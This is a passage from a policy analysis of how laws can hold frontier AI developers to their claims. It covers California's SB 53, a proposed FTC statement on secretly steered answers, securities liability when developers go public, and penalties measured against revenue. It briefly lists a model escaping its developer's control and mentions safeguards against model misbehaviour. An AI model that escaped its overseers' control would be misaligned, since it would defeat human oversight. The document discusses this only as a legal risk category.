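SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. The Florida State gunman killed two people and injured six. Nothing OpenAI said about protecting teenagers or preventing such a shooting would come under this ban. Neither would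 an ordinary capability claim, such as a benchmark score, unless it concealed a danger of this size.

The second ban is easier to enforce than most rules on safety claims because the attorney general can compare the company's statements with its framework, although the company writes the framework itself. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against the model misbehaving. The group said OpenAI's framework required those safeguards because the company had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording required them only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune.

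That dispute is about a few words in a document that OpenAI can rewrite. A developer that wants to avoid liability can test more carefully, or it can replace "we will" with "we may consider", which is much cheaper. SB 53 already requires developers to publish significant changes to their frameworks with their reasons, so they largely have to explain publicly when they weaken a commitment. The law would work better if the attorney general also treated a vague framework as a failure to publish a proper one.

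### The FTC's proposal on steering

The FTC has turned to a different complaint about frontier models, that their developers secretly steer the answers. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement "concerning the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems". The FTC reasons that people expect a chatbot to give the most accurate answer it can. If the developer has trained it to shade its answers for some other purpose and hasn't told them, the omission may be deceptive. The remedy is disclosure, so a developer could keep steering the answers if it told users what it was doing.

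Requiring developers to disclose how they steer their models' answers seems a modest remedy. It suits products that people use for advice, such as a chatbot that favoured its owner's advertisers in answers about medicines. It is hard to decide which steering should count, because all frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, to be polite and to handle political questions carefully. OpenAI publishes its rules for this in a long document called the Model Spec, but few ChatGPT users have read it, so it is unclear whether publishing such a document would be enough disclosure.

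The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has a more basic objection. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. Their objection is strong where the accurate answer is disputed. The FTC could cite the tax code to show that a developer had suppressed accuracy on a tax question, but on a question about immigration or gender, the commissioners would first have to adopt an official answer, and other commissioners might adopt a different one.

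The proposal probably wouldn't stop a state court from ordering the changes that Florida wants. The FTC Act overrides state law only when the two actually conflict, and a developer could usually obey both by adding the guardrails and disclosing them.

The FTC could avoid most of EFF's objection by limiting the statement to what developers say. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral but trains it with instructions to favour one side, the FTC can prove ordinary deception from those instructions, without deciding which side is right.

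The statement was still a proposal when EFF objected to it in August 2026. Even a final version would tell companies how the FTC reads existing law, but it would not be a rule. A developer that ignored it would face no automatic fine, and the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove deception.

### What going public adds

Frontier developers have raised very large sums from private investors, and fraud law already covers what they told them. Once developers list on a stock market, they are answerable to many more people, and for a while investors do not need to prove that anyone lied.

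Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. A company that sells shares this way must publish a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, if that document contains a false statement of an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue the company without showing that it knew the statement was false or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show they made a reasonable investigation.

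Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and its registration statement says that an outside laboratory found no way to make its model help with cyberattacks. In fact, the laboratory found several. When this comes out, the shares fall to $85 and the buyers sue. They could claim $15 a share, or $1.5 billion in total, less any part of the fall that the company can show had other causes. The maximum fine for the same statement under SB 53 is $1 million. However, the buyers would have to show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once other shares are trading.

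The threat of liability may do more good before a securities offering than after it. Banks that could be liable for a false statement send lawyers to ask for the evidence behind it, including any benchmark score the marketing team wants to cite. A company also lists its risks at length in the registration statement, because disclosed risks are harder to sue over. An enforcer can compare that list with the company's advertisements. If a developer warns investors that its models often make serious errors in legal work while telling law firms that they are reliable, the enforcer has good initial evidence for a deception case.

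Shareholders will have less power over Anthropic than over most listed companies. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on its share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public investors who think management has misled them can't vote it out, but they can sell their shares or sue. The arrangement could also help, since executives who don't fear a shareholder revolt have less reason to exaggerate before each quarter's results. It is unclear which effect is larger.

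The SEC can act earlier than investors can. News reports in October 2026 described an SEC review of AI companies' disclosures. A review doesn't mean that a company has done anything wrong. SEC staff can write to a company and ask it to support a statement, explain a figure or remove a claim, and the company usually amends the document. For a claim like "100%", staff could ask which set-up the figure applies to. That would be cheaper than any remedy described so far, and it would come before investors had paid.

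### Penalties and revenue

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. Revenue has almost certainly grown since, so the comparison below overstates how much these penalties would hurt the company now.

| Penalty | Maximum per violation | Time for OpenAI to earn it at $20 billion a year | Violations needed to reach 1% of that revenue |
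|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes | 200 |
| FTC, for breaking an order or rule | $53,088 | 84 seconds | About 3,770 |
| Florida, for a wilful violation | $10,000 | 16 seconds | 20,000 |

Florida's maximum fine of $10,000 per violation is the lowest, but it could produce the largest total, depending on how a court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, or half a year of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted ten advertising campaigns, the maximum would be $100,000, which OpenAI earns in under three minutes. A judge would be unlikely to impose a fine close to $10 billion, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would limit the amount. SB 53 allows fewer violations to be counted, because a developer publishes a limited number of statements about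 catastrophic risk.

One view is that money can't deter companies of this size. A false claim that raised revenue by 1% would bring in $200 million a year, and with a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty supports this view, since it may not have changed the company's conduct much. A $5 billion penalty would be a quarter of OpenAI's annual revenue at the rate Friar gave, and no law that covers a first false claim about AI would normally lead to one that large.

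But large companies have changed their claims for much less. Tesla gave up the name "Autopilot" in California when it faced a 30-day suspension, Apple withdrew its Siri advertisements before any court ordered it to, and Microsoft agreed to change its claims for Copilot after a recommendation that it was free to ignore. In each case somebody identified particular words, and the company could drop them without changing the product. Benchmark claims can be corrected in the same way. OpenAI would lose very little by adding "on an adapted set-up", and leaving it out would become embarrassing once rivals and reviewers pointed to the 70.3%. Businesses that buy AI models can also run their own tests and switch supplier, so a developer that exaggerates its scores may lose contracts.

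Reputation deters false claims much less when outsiders can't check them. A customer can't tell whether a developer tested a model for two months or one week, and a rival that suspects the claim is false may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Testing for as long as claimed is also expensive, because it delays release. Suppose releasing a model two months early raises revenue by 2% over those months. For a developer earning $20 billion a year, that is about $67 million, or 67 times SB 53's maximum fine for a false statement about the testing. Investor suits could cost the developer more, but only years later, and only if the truth comes out and the share price falls.

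An injunction can take away the $67 million itself by delaying the release until the statement about testing is true. It could be narrower than the one Florida wants. A judge could bar a developer that has misdescribed its safety testing from releasing its next model until an independent tester confirms that the company ran the tests it says it ran. The tester wouldn't have to decide whether the model was safe enough, a question courts are badly placed to answer. The developer could still do less testing, as long as it told the public how little it had done.
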